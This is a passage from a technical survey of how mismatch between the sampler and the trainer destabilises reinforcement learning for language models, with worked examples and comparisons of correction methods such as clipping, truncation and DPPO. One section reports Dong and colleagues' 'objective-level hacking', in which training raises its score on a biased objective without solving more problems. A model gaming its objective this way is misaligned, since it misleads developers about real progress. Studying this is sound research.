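*Routing replay* applies the same idea to mixture-of-experts models. The sampler records which experts it used for each token, and the trainer uses those experts instead of choosing its own. This removes the large jumps that occur when a token goes to a different expert, but not ordinary rounding. In Zhu and colleagues' measurements, 56.1% of the usual mismatch remained with replay, and two runs of the trainer alone differed by nearly as much.

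Replay also changes what the model learns. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Router Drift Control* that an expert receives a direct gradient from a token only if the token passes through it. Suppose the sampler used experts 3 and 7, but the trainer's router now selects 3 and 9. Replay trains expert 7 on that token instead of expert 9, although the current policy would use expert 9. They call this disagreement *router drift*, and it can come from weight updates as well as rounding. It may not show up in token probabilities, since two experts can give the same output for a token.

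Their alternative leaves the trainer's router alone. For each rollout, it compares how often sampler and trainer used each expert, and it drops the 8% of rollouts with the largest disagreement, comparing only rollouts of similar length. They combined it with truncated importance sampling. With Qwen3-30B-A3B and one update per batch, the best scores during training were:

| Method | ZebraLogic | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
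|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.2 | 77.7 | 65.2 | 96.6 |
| GRPO with routing replay | 63.0 | 74.9 | 65.4 | 97.6 |
| GRPO with truncated importance sampling | 66.1 | 80.0 | 71.3 | 98.2 |
| The same, with high-drift rollouts dropped | 73.9 | 78.5 | 72.4 | 97.8 |

Replay made little difference here. Dropping high-drift rollouts clearly helped on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, but not in mathematics. In asynchronous training, dropping them raised the average of the two AIME scores by 5.5 points over truncated importance sampling alone and by 4.5 points over replay. These are each run's best scores, so they do not show whether a run collapsed afterwards.

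### Bit-for-bit agreement

The most thorough remedy is to make both programs produce exactly the same bits. In an early demonstration, vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, engineers checked every kernel that vLLM and the trainer TorchTitan used and replaced those that differed. Jiang's IsoExec records every choice that can affect rounding, such as the order of a sum, and does not run if the two programs' records differ. Both systems, like VeXact, make the sampler and trainer add numbers in the same order, so neither can use the order that suits it best.

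UNIMATCH avoids most of this overhead by making the order of addition irrelevant. For example, one GPU might compute ((a + b) + c) + d, while a pair of GPUs computes (a + b) + (c + d). Where possible, UNIMATCH divides the work so that each GPU computes whole sums, leaving no partial sums to combine. Elsewhere, it converts the terms to integers on a common scale before adding them, since integer addition gives the same answer in any order.

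| System | Time compared with ordinary training | Length of comparison | Effect of exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with TorchTitan | 2.4 times | 100 steps | Higher reward |
| VeXact | 7.3 to 10.9 times, as measured by Zhu and colleagues | Over 280 steps | No collapse |
| IsoExec | 1.25 times | 50 steps | No meaningful gain in reward |
| UNIMATCH | 0.98 to 1.04 times | 300 steps | No collapse |

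The models and hardware differ, so the times are only roughly comparable. UNIMATCH's trainer also needed 21% to 34% more peak memory, and each new type of layer that splits a sum requires new code in both programs. The guarantee holds only on GPUs that return the same bits for each instruction. For a supported model on suitable hardware, though, speed is no longer a strong reason to accept mismatch.

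### Separating weight lag from kernel mismatch

Exact agreement does not make a stale rollout fresh. In asynchronous training, the importance ratio contains both effects:

π_trainer,new ÷ μ_sampler,old = (π_trainer,new ÷ π_trainer,old) × (π_trainer,old ÷ μ_sampler,old)

The ratio of the trainer's probability for a token under the new weights to the sampler's under the old weights is the product of two factors, weight lag and kernel mismatch. Suppose that under the old weights the sampler gave a token 40% and the trainer gave it 44%, and that under the new weights the trainer gives it 55%. The full ratio is 55/40 = 1.375, of which weight lag contributes a factor of 55/44 = 1.25 and kernel mismatch a factor of 44/40 = 1.1. Both factors multiply over the tokens of a rollout, so mismatch affects asynchronous training too, as Zhu and colleagues note.

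*REINFORCE Zero*, a November 2026 paper by Hu, Zhang and colleagues at Nvidia, treats the two factors in the importance ratio, staleness and numerical mismatch, as separate problems. It argues that aligning the sampling and training kernels makes asynchronous training with importance sampling stable. With aligned kernels, the mismatch factor is 1, and the ratio measures only how the weights have changed. The two problems may also need different remedies. The VeXact paper cites Marek and Ryabinin's finding that PPO clipping works against staleness but fails against numerical mismatch.

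### Disagreement over severity

Tolerating mismatch would take far fewer resources than removing it, and some results suggest that developers can do so without much harm. Using 8-bit numbers speeds up sampling, but the usual 8-bit format keeps only four significant bits. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* nevertheless reports that models trained on 8-bit rollouts performed as well as those trained on BF16 rollouts, provided the trainer applied truncated importance sampling.

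*Unified FP8* (LMSYS, 2025), from the organisation behind the SGLang sampler, reports that when the sampler used 8 bits and the trainer used BF16, the mismatch between them grew with the size of the mixture-of-experts model. Using 8 bits in both programs effectively removed the part of the mismatch due to low precision, and training became faster and more stable. LMSYS (2026) has since extended this approach to a 4-bit format for expert weights, with the sampler and trainer rounding weights in exactly the same way.

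Jiang describes a run at the other extreme, in which the company Fireworks trained GLM-5.2. The KL divergence between trainer and sampler was only about 0.013, but clipping discarded roughly 45% of tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20. When the trainer and sampler agreed bit for bit, clipping discarded no tokens and training remained stable.

Mild mismatch may take longer to do harm, which would reconcile these reports. Zhu and colleagues' runs support this. For the first 120 steps, the ordinary run solved almost the same share of problems as the exact one. Over the next 100 steps it fell behind by 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, then collapsed. If Zhu and colleagues had stopped at step 50, as Jiang did, they too would have seen no benefit from exact agreement.

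Duration is probably only part of the explanation, because the mismatch changes during training. *Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that its size depends on how training has changed the weights, and that smaller updates can suppress it. In Zhu and colleagues' two runs that collapsed, the mismatch began to rise 12 to 28 steps before the gradients and scores changed. A run that starts with a small mismatch may therefore end with a large one, and a lower learning rate may postpone or prevent this. Model size alone is not a full explanation either, since vLLM's engineers saw a difference within 100 steps on a model with only 1.7 billion parameters.

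The runs above differ in model, data and learning rate as well as in the size of the mismatch, so they cannot show how long a given amount of mismatch is safe. A direct test would vary only the size of the mismatch and record how long each run lasts. The question matters for large projects, whose runs may last far longer than these experiments. Microsoft AI (2026), for example, designed the reinforcement learning for its model MAI-Thinking-1 to keep producing gains over many thousands of steps.

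## How mismatch biases updates and collapses training

Stale weights or rounding errors mean that the trainer learns from text that a slightly different policy wrote. It is not obvious why such small differences can ruin a run that has gone well for hundreds of steps, since most random errors average out over many updates. Some researchers blame noisy updates, and others blame a small but persistent bias in the updates.

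Li and Liu (2025) treat both with a standard result about gradient ascent. Let g be the true gradient of the expected reward, ĝ the trainer's estimate of it from one batch, and η the learning rate. If the gradient changes smoothly with the weights, the expected gain from one update is at least

η × g·E[ĝ] − (L ÷ 2) × η² × E[|ĝ|²]

where E[·] is an average over possible batches and L measures how fast the gradient can change. The first term is large when the average estimate points the same way as g. *Bias* is an error in that average, and if it is bad enough the term becomes negative. *Variance* is the scatter of the estimates around their average, and it enlarges the amount subtracted. Halving the learning rate halves the first term but quarters the second. Smaller steps therefore help against variance, but with a strong bias they only take the model in the wrong direction more slowly.

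### Whole-rollout weights and their variance

Importance sampling removes the bias by weighting each rollout by its importance ratio, π(y) ÷ μ(y). But this ratio is the product of the rollout's token ratios, so small differences compound over many tokens. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025) gives an example in which the trainer assigns every token 1.1 times the probability that the sampler did. The rollout's ratio is then 2.6 after 10 tokens and about 13,780 after 100.

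Across many rollouts, the *chi-squared divergence* measures how widely the ratios vary. For a single token it is

χ² = Σ (π − μ)² ÷ μ

summed over the vocabulary. If the sampler gives two tokens 50% each and the trainer gives them 51.6% and 48.4%, χ² is about 0.001. The average squared ratio under the sampler is 1 + χ². Suppose that χ² is the same after every prefix. Averaging over the last token then gives a factor of 1 + χ², whatever came before it, and the same step applies to the token before that, back to the start of the rollout. For T tokens, the average squared weight is therefore (1 + χ²)^T.

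The average weight is always 1, so in a large batch the effective sample size introduced earlier approaches 1 ÷ (1 + χ²)^T as a share of the rollouts. With χ² at 0.001 per token:

| Tokens per rollout | Average squared weight | Effective share | Effective rollouts out of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 90% | 927 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 37% | 377 |
| 3,000 | 20 | 5% | 51 |
| 10,000 | about 22,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 |

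A real batch cannot have an effective size below one, so the last row means that a single rollout largely determines the update. If the sum of the log ratios is approximately normal, the typical rollout at 10,000 tokens has a weight of about 0.007, while the heaviest rollouts, about one in 1,300, carry half of the total weight. Nearly half of all batches of 1,024 rollouts contain none of these. Such batches give estimates that are too low and overstate the effective sample size.

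The real numbers are probably less extreme, because language models give many tokens a probability close to 1, and these tokens add little to the divergence. If only a tenth of the tokens in a 10,000-token rollout had a χ² of 0.001 and the rest had a χ² of zero, the factor would be 2.7 again. But the factor still grows exponentially with the number of uncertain tokens.

In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) relate the effective sample size to the noise in training. If the importance weights are only weakly correlated with the gradients, the variance of the update is roughly the variance of one rollout's gradient divided by the effective sample size. A batch of 1,024 old rollouts, each 3,000 tokens long, would therefore give an update about as noisy as one from 51 fresh rollouts.

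### Token weights and their bias

Most methods avoid the product by weighting each token separately:

Σ r × A × ∇ log π(token | prefix)

Here r is the importance ratio of that one token, usually close to 1, so the variance stays low. The ratio does not correct for how often the sampler reached the prefix, or for how the sampler continued after the token, which still affects the reward.

In the algebra example from earlier, the old policy began 10% of its solutions by factoring, and the new one begins 60% that way. If the two policies agree about everything after the first step, every later token has a ratio of 1, so token weighting doesn't adjust those tokens. The tokens after factoring then get a sixth of the weight they should have, and those after other openings get 2.25 times the weight they should have.

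Li and Liu show that the bias of token weighting is of the order of T² × Δ, where T is the number of tokens in the rollout and Δ is the largest share of probability that differs between the policies at any token (0.016 in the 51.6% example). One factor of T arises because, for each token, the policies may diverge at any of the other T − 1 tokens, earlier or later, and the chance that they diverge somewhere is at most about (T − 1) × Δ. The other arises because the update adds up such an error for each of T tokens. Doubling the length can therefore quadruple the total bias. But a longer rollout also has more token gradients to add, so relative to the size of the update, the bias may grow only in proportion to length.

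Mismatch at an early token matters more because it can affect more of the tokens that follow. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a bound that weights the mismatch at position t in proportion to T − t, where T is the rollout length. In a 10,000-token rollout, a mismatch at token 100 can affect 9,900 later tokens, compared with only 100 for a mismatch at token 9,900.

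These worst-case results can be far too pessimistic. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) study a related error, the difference between the gain in reward that token weighting predicts and the actual gain. For a rollout of T = 4,096 tokens with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at any token, the classical bound on this error is 1,677, although the reward itself lies between 0 and 1. They prove a tighter bound of 35, which grows as T^1.5. Another bound grows in proportion to T and is 8.2 if the KL divergence over the whole rollout is only 0.01. None of these bounds guarantees that an update helps, but they show that quadratic growth is an upper limit rather than a measured rate.

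### When token weights are accurate enough

Alibaba's Qwen team gives a condition under which token weighting works. As Zheng, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, explain, it is a first-order approximation to weighting whole rollouts. Write each token ratio as 1 + d. The exact weight is the product of all these terms, and the approximation replaces it with

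1 + the sum of all the d's

which leaves out every term that multiplies two or more d's together. Taking the gradient of this simpler expression gives exactly the token-weighted update.

If 1,000 tokens each have a ratio of 1.0001, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. If each ratio is 1.01, the product is about 21,000 and the approximation gives 11. The policies must be close enough that their differences stay small when compounded over a whole rollout. Since the ratio reflects both numerical mismatch and stale weights, Zheng and colleagues conclude that both have to be small.

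They tested this on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, solving mathematics problems in up to 32,768 tokens. To make the mismatch large, they used 8-bit numbers for sampling and BF16 for training. With one update per batch, token weighting gave the most stable training and the best scores. When they removed the ratio, the run collapsed quickly and the model's *entropy*, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell sharply. Routing replay reduced the mismatch but did not prevent this collapse.

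This is encouraging for token weighting, since the theory guarantees so little at such lengths. But token weighting alone was not enough when Zheng and colleagues split each set of rollouts into two or more batches and made one update on each, so that later updates used older data. Training then collapsed early without both clipping and routing replay.

Another of their runs divided each rollout's update by its length. This also breaks the approximation, because it weights long and short rollouts differently from the true objective. The run scored lower but remained stable. Bias alone therefore doesn't necessarily cause collapse, and a good explanation should cover which kinds of bias do.

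### Drift: learning when there is nothing to learn

Marek and Ryabinin single out one kind of bias, which they call *drift*. Consider a single prefix. Let p be the trainer's policy, q the sampler's, R the reward that the rollout eventually earns, and s = ∇ log p(token | prefix) the direction that makes the sampled token more probable. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Applied to R and s, this gives

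E_q[R × s] = E_q[R] × E_q[s] + Cov_q(R, s)

The left side is the average update without importance ratios. On the right, the covariance is the *signal*, since it depends on which tokens led to which rewards. The other term, the *drift*, depends on the rewards only through their average, so it doesn't reflect which tokens were good or bad.

The probabilities of all tokens must add up to 1, so when the sampler and trainer agree, the updates that raise and lower them cancel on average and the drift is zero. The updates no longer cancel when the two policies differ.

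Suppose that there are two possible tokens. The trainer gives each 50%, the sampler gives them 60% and 40%, and every rollout earns a reward of 1. There is nothing to learn, because both tokens do equally well. If the sampler draws the first token, the gradient on that token's logit is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. If it draws the second, the gradient on the first logit is −0.5. The average is

0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1

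So the update makes the first token more probable only because the sampler draws it more often. Supervised training with the sampler as the teacher would give the same gradient.

Importance ratios remove the drift. They are 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83 for the first token and 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25 for the second, which makes the average 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. If the trainer caps the ratios at 1.2 to limit the variance, 0.01 of drift returns. Per-token ratios are enough to cancel drift at a given prefix, which fits the Qwen team's result that training collapsed without the ratio and was stable with it.

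Drift remains even after subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does. The subtraction makes the advantages average zero across a question's rollouts, but not at each prefix, where drift arises. Say a model solves a question half the time. Its chance of success rises to 80% after a good first step and falls to 20% after a mistake, so the expected advantages there are +0.3 and −0.3. If the next word is "so" or "thus", with the same 50% and 60% as above, the drift on "so" is +0.03 after the good step and −0.03 after the mistake. The update therefore moves the trainer toward the sampler after the good step and away from it after the mistake, even though the choice of word doesn't affect the answer.

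### The feedback loop

With a fixed sampler, a gradient of 0.1 would do little damage because it would shrink as the trainer approached the sampler. In reinforcement learning, however, the system regularly copies the trainer's new weights to the sampler. If the sampler has a consistent bias, such as one from low-precision arithmetic, each new copy is biased in the same direction as the last, so the gradient persists.

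The two-token example shows the difference. The sampler's odds on the first token (60 to 40) are 1.5 times the trainer's (50 to 50). Suppose that every refresh restores this factor of 1.5, that the reward is still always 1, and that each update moves the logits by exactly the average gradient. The probabilities of the first token are then:

| Updates | Trainer, fixed sampler | Trainer, refreshed sampler | Refreshed sampler |
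|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 65% |
| 5 | 60% | 71% | 79% |
| 10 | 60% | 83% | 88% |
| 20 | 60% | 91% | 94% |

With a fixed sampler, the trainer settles at 60%. With a refreshed one, it keeps chasing a target that moves ahead of it, until it has almost stopped using the second token. No rollout ever earned less than any other. (Real updates are far smaller, so a real run would take many more steps.)

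The loop requires a persistent bias. If the sign of the error were random at each refresh, most of the effects would cancel out. Rounding errors are partly harmless for this reason, since the one-sided part of the mismatch that Zhu and colleagues measured stayed small during normal training.

### Fixed and refreshed samplers compared

Marek and Ryabinin tested the loop on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and shifted the sampler's weights slightly away from the trainer's to create a controlled mismatch. In some runs they never updated the sampler, and in others they refreshed it after every update. They combined each arrangement with three reward schemes:

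| Rewards for right and wrong answers | Fixed sampler | Refreshed sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | Stable | Least stable |
| 0 and −1 | Unstable | In between |
| Reward minus group average | Unstable | Most stable |

The reversal in the first row is the most informative result. With rewards of 1 and 0, the model learns to imitate the sampler's successful rollouts. This is supervised training with a definite end point if the sampler is fixed, but if the sampler is refreshed, the model imitates a biased copy of itself. Both setups start with the same data and learning rule, so the difference must come from refreshing the sampler.

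Training with a fixed sampler was unstable under the other two schemes because both include negative values, which cause the problem with stored bad answers described earlier. Refreshing the sampler largely avoids this problem. Subtracting the group average then helps because it makes the average reward smaller for most prefixes, which reduces the drift.

This explains why a student can train stably on text from DeepSeek-R1 that it might almost never have written itself, while a model can collapse when it learns from a copy of itself that differs only by rounding. Learning from a distant teacher changes the student strongly at first, but the target stays fixed. The mismatch with a near copy has a weaker effect that never ends. Even when training is stable, the student can still learn a bad teacher's habits.

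If drift accumulates, larger mismatch should cause earlier collapse. This happened in tests of Qwen3-0.6B with three levels of noise in the sampler's weights. DPPO, which drops tokens whose probabilities differ too much, collapsed at about steps 160, 80 and 20 as the noise increased. Truncated importance sampling was stable at the lowest noise level but collapsed at about steps 180 and 40 at the higher two. At the highest level, only runs that used score centering, which subtracts the drift, remained stable.

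The last result is the best evidence that drift is a cause and not only a symptom, because the subtraction does not change the signal term and uses no importance ratios. But the experimental setup somewhat favours this explanation. The added noise stayed the same throughout each run, as the loop requires. The rollouts were also limited to 512 tokens for the small models and 1,024 for a larger one. The variance of whole-rollout weights and the bias from changed prefixes both grow with length, so drift might be a smaller part of the problem at 30,000 tokens.

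### How training can widen the mismatch

In the two-token example, the sampler's bias stayed the same. In real runs the mismatch often grows, even though the software does not change. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, explain this with another covariance. When the sampler differs from the trainer, the objective that the trainer maximises contains an extra term, approximately

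Σ Cov(X, q ÷ p)

where X is a token's contribution to the intended objective and q ÷ p is the sampler's probability for it divided by the trainer's. This term rises if the sampler overrates tokens that contribute a lot and underrates those that contribute little. The model can therefore improve its score on the biased objective by making the two programs disagree in a convenient pattern, without solving any more problems.

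To test this, Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics, with four updates per set of rollouts. Truncated importance sampling clearly slowed the growth of the mismatch, and entropy fell more slowly too. The correction changes only the objective, not the software, so the biased objective must have contributed to the growth. The mismatch still grew, so there was probably another source.

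Clipping may make the mismatch grow. Dong and colleagues held the lower clipping limit fixed and varied the upper one between 1.2 and 1.28. The mismatch grew faster with tighter limits, although even the tightest clipped only about 0.35% of tokens after 400 updates. A method that clips whole rollouts removed 9% to 15% of them without abnormal growth in the mismatch. Dong and colleagues argue that clipping single tokens changes the tokens' relative weights, which biases the objective much as the mismatch does. This seems to contradict the Qwen team's finding that clipping prevents collapse, but both may be right, since clipping limits how far the policy moves from the old one and also distorts the direction of the move.

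The VeXact paper provides more evidence of a systematic bias. It measured how much each token's contribution to the loss changed when the trainer recomputed the old probabilities. The changes were larger for tokens with negative advantages than for those with positive ones, whereas changes caused by plain noise should average out. There was no such difference when the programs agreed exactly.

### Heavy-tailed ratios as a rival explanation

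Huang and colleagues attribute collapse to variance instead. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH with rollouts up to ten updates old. To correct for this, they weighted whole rollouts and capped the weights at 8, which had delayed collapse the longest of the caps and filters they tried. The effective sample size declined and then collapsed. The KL divergence between sampler and trainer jumped, and training reward and test accuracy fell sharply. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) gives a similar account, in which a few rollouts dominate each update.

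The order of events fits Huang and colleagues' explanation that variance is the cause, but it would also fit drift. Drift pulls the policies apart, which makes the importance ratios more uneven and lowers the effective sample size. The cap of 8 also brings back some bias. Their method shrinks the learning rate as the effective sample size falls, and it kept training stable with data up to 128 updates old. This result fits variance as the cause, but smaller updates would also slow drift.

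Uneven weights cannot explain why training also collapsed in runs without importance ratios, where every token had a weight of 1. Both the Qwen team and Marek and Ryabinin had such runs. The same runs became stable, or lasted longer, when the researchers added token ratios, which usually increase variance but reduce drift.

Variance explains the harm from old rollouts better than it explains the harm from rounding errors. When Marek and Ryabinin refreshed the sampler only once every 64 updates, they had to combine drift removal with importance ratios to get the best result. After 64 updates, the trainer would generate noticeably different text, so the sampler's data no longer show which tokens lead to reward under the new policy. Correcting this requires importance ratios, which add variance when they are large.

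A single token can also disrupt training. Suppose that a change of experts in a mixture-of-experts model raises a token's probability from 0.1% in the sampler to 90% in the trainer, a ratio of 900. PPO's clipping limits the effect of this ratio if the advantage is positive, but not if it is negative, as Li and colleagues point out in *Trust Region Masking*. One such token in a failed rollout can therefore produce an enormous gradient solely because of a numerical mismatch. This would explain the sudden gradient explosions that Liu and colleagues saw, but not the slower declines in which gradients look normal at first.

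### Sharp regions and lost entropy

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation* that the same rounding error matters more late in training because updates can move a model into *sharp* regions, where a tiny change in its internal numbers produces a large change in its probabilities. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and an error raises the logit of one by 0.05. Its probability rises from 50% to 51%. If later training makes the model ten times more sensitive, the same error raises the logit by 0.5 and the probability to 62%.

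In their test, Ye and colleagues add small random disturbances to the trainer's internal numbers during updates, which favours policies that do not depend on the exact values of those numbers. Over 1,840 steps, the most extreme importance ratios grew explosively in an ordinary run but not in a run with the disturbances. The disturbances also narrowed the range of ratios immediately when applied to the same model and the same rollouts, especially for improbable tokens. The benefit therefore does not come only from how the disturbances change the model over the course of training.

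This explanation mostly complements the drift account. Sharpness determines how large a difference a given rounding error makes, and drift determines which way the resulting update pushes the model. A sharper model has a larger mismatch and therefore more drift, which could make the model sharper still. *Beyond Precision* reports that gradient noise and the mismatch rise together during training, which is consistent with this explanation but does not establish whether the noise or the mismatch comes first.

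Loss of entropy is another commonly suspected cause of collapse. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one continuation stops sampling alternatives, so it can no longer discover better ones. In the two-token example, however, the loop itself causes the loss of entropy. Entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.43 bits in 20 updates, although the rewards favor neither token. Entropy also dropped sharply when the Qwen team removed the importance ratio, and declined more slowly when Dong and colleagues added one. Both results are consistent with biased updates being partly responsible for the loss of entropy. Once entropy begins to fall, the decline could still make training worse.

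Drift can also raise entropy. If the sampler were biased toward improbable tokens, the same loop would spread the trainer's probability more evenly across tokens until the model produced nonsense.

Training can also fail while entropy looks normal. *RAGEN-2* describes agents whose reasoning stays varied but no longer depends on the task. Entropy misses this failure because it measures variety among answers to one input. A measure of how easily the reasoning could be matched to its input predicted final performance much better than entropy did. The proposed cause is a weak learning signal. When attempts at the same task earn nearly equal rewards, other terms in the objective that ignore the input dominate the update. This can happen without mismatch, so a fall in reward is not enough to show that the sampler caused it.

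## Methods that correct for mismatch

A developer who accepts some mismatch can still change the update so that it does less harm. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* distinguishes methods that limit how stale the data become from methods that change the objective to tolerate stale data. Most changes to the objective begin with the same update for each token:

w × A × ∇ log π(token | prefix)

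Here A is the advantage and w is a weight computed from the importance ratio r = π ÷ μ. Setting w = 1 leaves the mismatch uncorrected. Setting w = r weights each token to match how often the trainer would have produced it, but a few large ratios can dominate the batch. Clipping, truncation and masking change w to limit the effect of the largest ratios, but each adds some bias.

To compare these methods, suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 10% and the trainer now gives it 50%, so the ratio r is 5. The token's advantage is +1 if it comes from a good rollout and −1 if from a bad one.

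### Clipping

The clipped objective of PPO and GRPO has the same gradient as this rule:

w = 0 if A > 0 and r > 1 + ε
w = 0 if A < 0 and r < 1 − ε
w = r otherwise

With ε at 0.2, the example token drops out of the update if its rollout was good, since the trainer has already raised its probability beyond the limit. If the rollout was bad, the token stays in at five times its normal weight. The training library verl adds a second limit, called dual clipping, which drops tokens from bad rollouts when r exceeds 3.

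DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. This helps rare tokens most. Under the usual upper limit, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, even though it may start a useful new line of reasoning.

Clipping also depends on using a ratio that compares the trainer's policy with the sampler's. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K and refreshed the sampler every 96 updates. The software computed the ratio against probabilities that the trainer had recomputed just before its single update on each batch. Every ratio was therefore exactly 1, and clipping never removed a token, even as the KL divergence between sampler and trainer rose to between 7 and 9 per token. In all three runs, accuracy peaked at about 73%, then fell to between 10%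 and 28%. Runs that used the sampler's recorded probabilities and truncated the ratios ended at 76% to 79%. A clip rate of exactly zero on stale data is a good reason to check which probabilities the code uses.

### Truncation and masking

*Truncated importance sampling* caps the ratio:

w = min(r, 2)

A cap of 2 on the importance weight is a common default. CISPO, a method from MiniMax, also truncates the weight, so every token keeps some influence on the update.

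*Masked importance sampling* discards extreme tokens. The version in IcePop, from Ant Group's Ling team, uses

w = r if 0.5 ≤ r ≤ 5, and 0 otherwise

The example token then contributes:

| Rule | Good rollout | Bad rollout |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | +1 | −1 |
| Exact token ratio | +5 | −5 |
| Clipping, 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 | −5 |
| Clipping with the extra limit of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Truncation at 2 | +2 | −2 |
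| Masking outside 0.5 to 5 | +5 | −5 |

The token's ratio of 5 is exactly IcePop's upper limit. If the trainer gave the token a probability of 51% instead of 50%, the ratio would be 5.1 and both entries in the last row would be zero.

The sampler draws this token 10% of the time. A weight of 5, the exact ratio, makes it count as if the sampler had drawn it 50% of the time, which is correct for the trainer. Truncating the weight to 2 lowers that figure to 20%, which introduces a known bias. But it also greatly reduces noise, because the token adds only 0.1 × 2² = 0.4 to the average squared weight, compared with 0.1 × 5² = 2.5 for the exact ratio. Masking keeps the exact ratio inside its range, but the model learns nothing from tokens outside it, and these may be the ones on which the two policies differ most.

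### Rules for whole rollouts

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives all tokens of a rollout one ratio, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

s = [π(y) ÷ μ(y)]^(1/T)

where T is the number of tokens. GSPO clips s as PPO clips r, but within very tight limits. Marek and Ryabinin list defaults of 0.9997 and 1.0004.

Suppose every other token in the rollout has a ratio of 1. In a rollout of 1,000 tokens, the one token with a ratio of 5 makes s equal to 5^(1/1,000), or about 1.0016. This is over the limit, so if the rollout is good, GSPO drops all 1,000 tokens from the update. In a rollout of 10,000 tokens, s is only about 1.00016, so GSPO keeps every token at almost normal weight. The exact importance ratio of the rollout is 5 in both cases. GSPO therefore works mostly as a filter on rollouts and barely reweights those that pass.

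According to Ritter, Oertell and colleagues in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, DeepSeek-V3.2 also deletes rollouts that have become unlikely under the learned policy.

Tian and colleagues provide the best evidence that deleting single tokens may not be enough. They reused rollouts from one frozen policy for 1,024 updates. With the usual limits, clipping discarded more and more tokens, and accuracy levelled off early. With limits of 0 and 5, the model learned quickly at first, then collapsed. Before each collapse, some tokens in failed rollouts had become extremely unlikely, with probability ratios below a threshold such as 0.0001.

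Masking only those unlikely tokens did not prevent the collapse, but masking the tokens after them did, even when the unlikely tokens stayed in. This fits the earlier argument about prefixes. If a token with a ratio of 0.0001 comes just before one with a ratio of 0.9, token weighting gives the later token a weight of 0.9, although the learned policy would almost never reach its prefix. By default, Tian and colleagues drop the whole failed rollout if it contains one of these unlikely tokens.

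### Second-moment limits and divergence masks

M2PO sets a limit for the batch instead of for each token. It measures the second moment of the log ratios,

average of (log r)² over the tokens ≤ 0.04

and masks the most extreme tokens until the batch meets the limit. The example token contributes (log 5)², or about 2.6. If it is the only unusual token in a batch of 1,000, the average is 0.0026 and the token can stay. If one token in 50 is like it, the average is 0.052 and some have to go.

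Tian and colleagues compared M2PO with their own method, which uses wide clipping limits and deletes bad rollouts, on five models. On average, standard GRPO with nearly fresh data scored 43.2 on mathematics benchmarks. At a staleness of 1,024, GRPO with ordinary clipping scored 37.4, M2PO 42.8, and their method 43.5. These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they would not reveal a late collapse, but they show that very old rollouts still contain much of what a model can learn from fresh ones.

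Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the ratio is the wrong measure of how far a policy has moved. If a token rises from 0.01% to 1%, its ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although only about one percentage point of probability has moved. If a token falls from 99% to 80%, its ratio is 0.81 and it passes, although 19 points have moved. The usual theory of safe policy updates limits the *total variation* between the two policies,

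½ Σ |π − μ| = ½ × average of |r − 1| over the sampler's tokens

so PPO's test of |r − 1| on one sampled token is a very noisy estimate of the quantity that matters.

Their method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), uses the clipping rule with a different test. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026), the simplest version keeps w = r unless the update would push the token further from the sampler and

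|π(token) − μ(token)| > δ

With δ at 0.2, the example token's probability has moved by 0.4, which is over the limit, so the token is dropped from the update in a good rollout but keeps its weight of 5 in a bad one. A token that had risen from 0.1% to 0.5% would have the same ratio but would be kept in both cases, because its probability moved by only 0.004. On AIME 2024, DPPO clearly beat GRPO with the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, even without routing replay.

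DPPO's test is better than PPO's but still crude. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) criticizes DPPO for using only the sampled token's ratio to decide which way the update would move the policy. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* argues against using the same threshold at every position, because early mismatch can affect more of the rollout. DPPO also doesn't cap the weight itself, so a rare token can pass the test with a very large ratio.

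### An off-policy reading of GRPO

All these rules treat the ratio as a repair to a method that needs fresh data. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* derives the core of GRPO without assuming fresh data at all:

1. Take as the goal a higher reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the current policy. Under the best policy, r(y) − τ log[π(y) ÷ π_now(y)] has the same value for every answer y to a question, where r(y) is the reward.
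2. For any set of answers, penalise the squared differences between these values.
3. Take one gradient step from the current policy, at which every log ratio is zero.

The result is the familiar update, which weights each answer's gradient by its reward minus the group mean. The derivation does not depend on where the answers came from.

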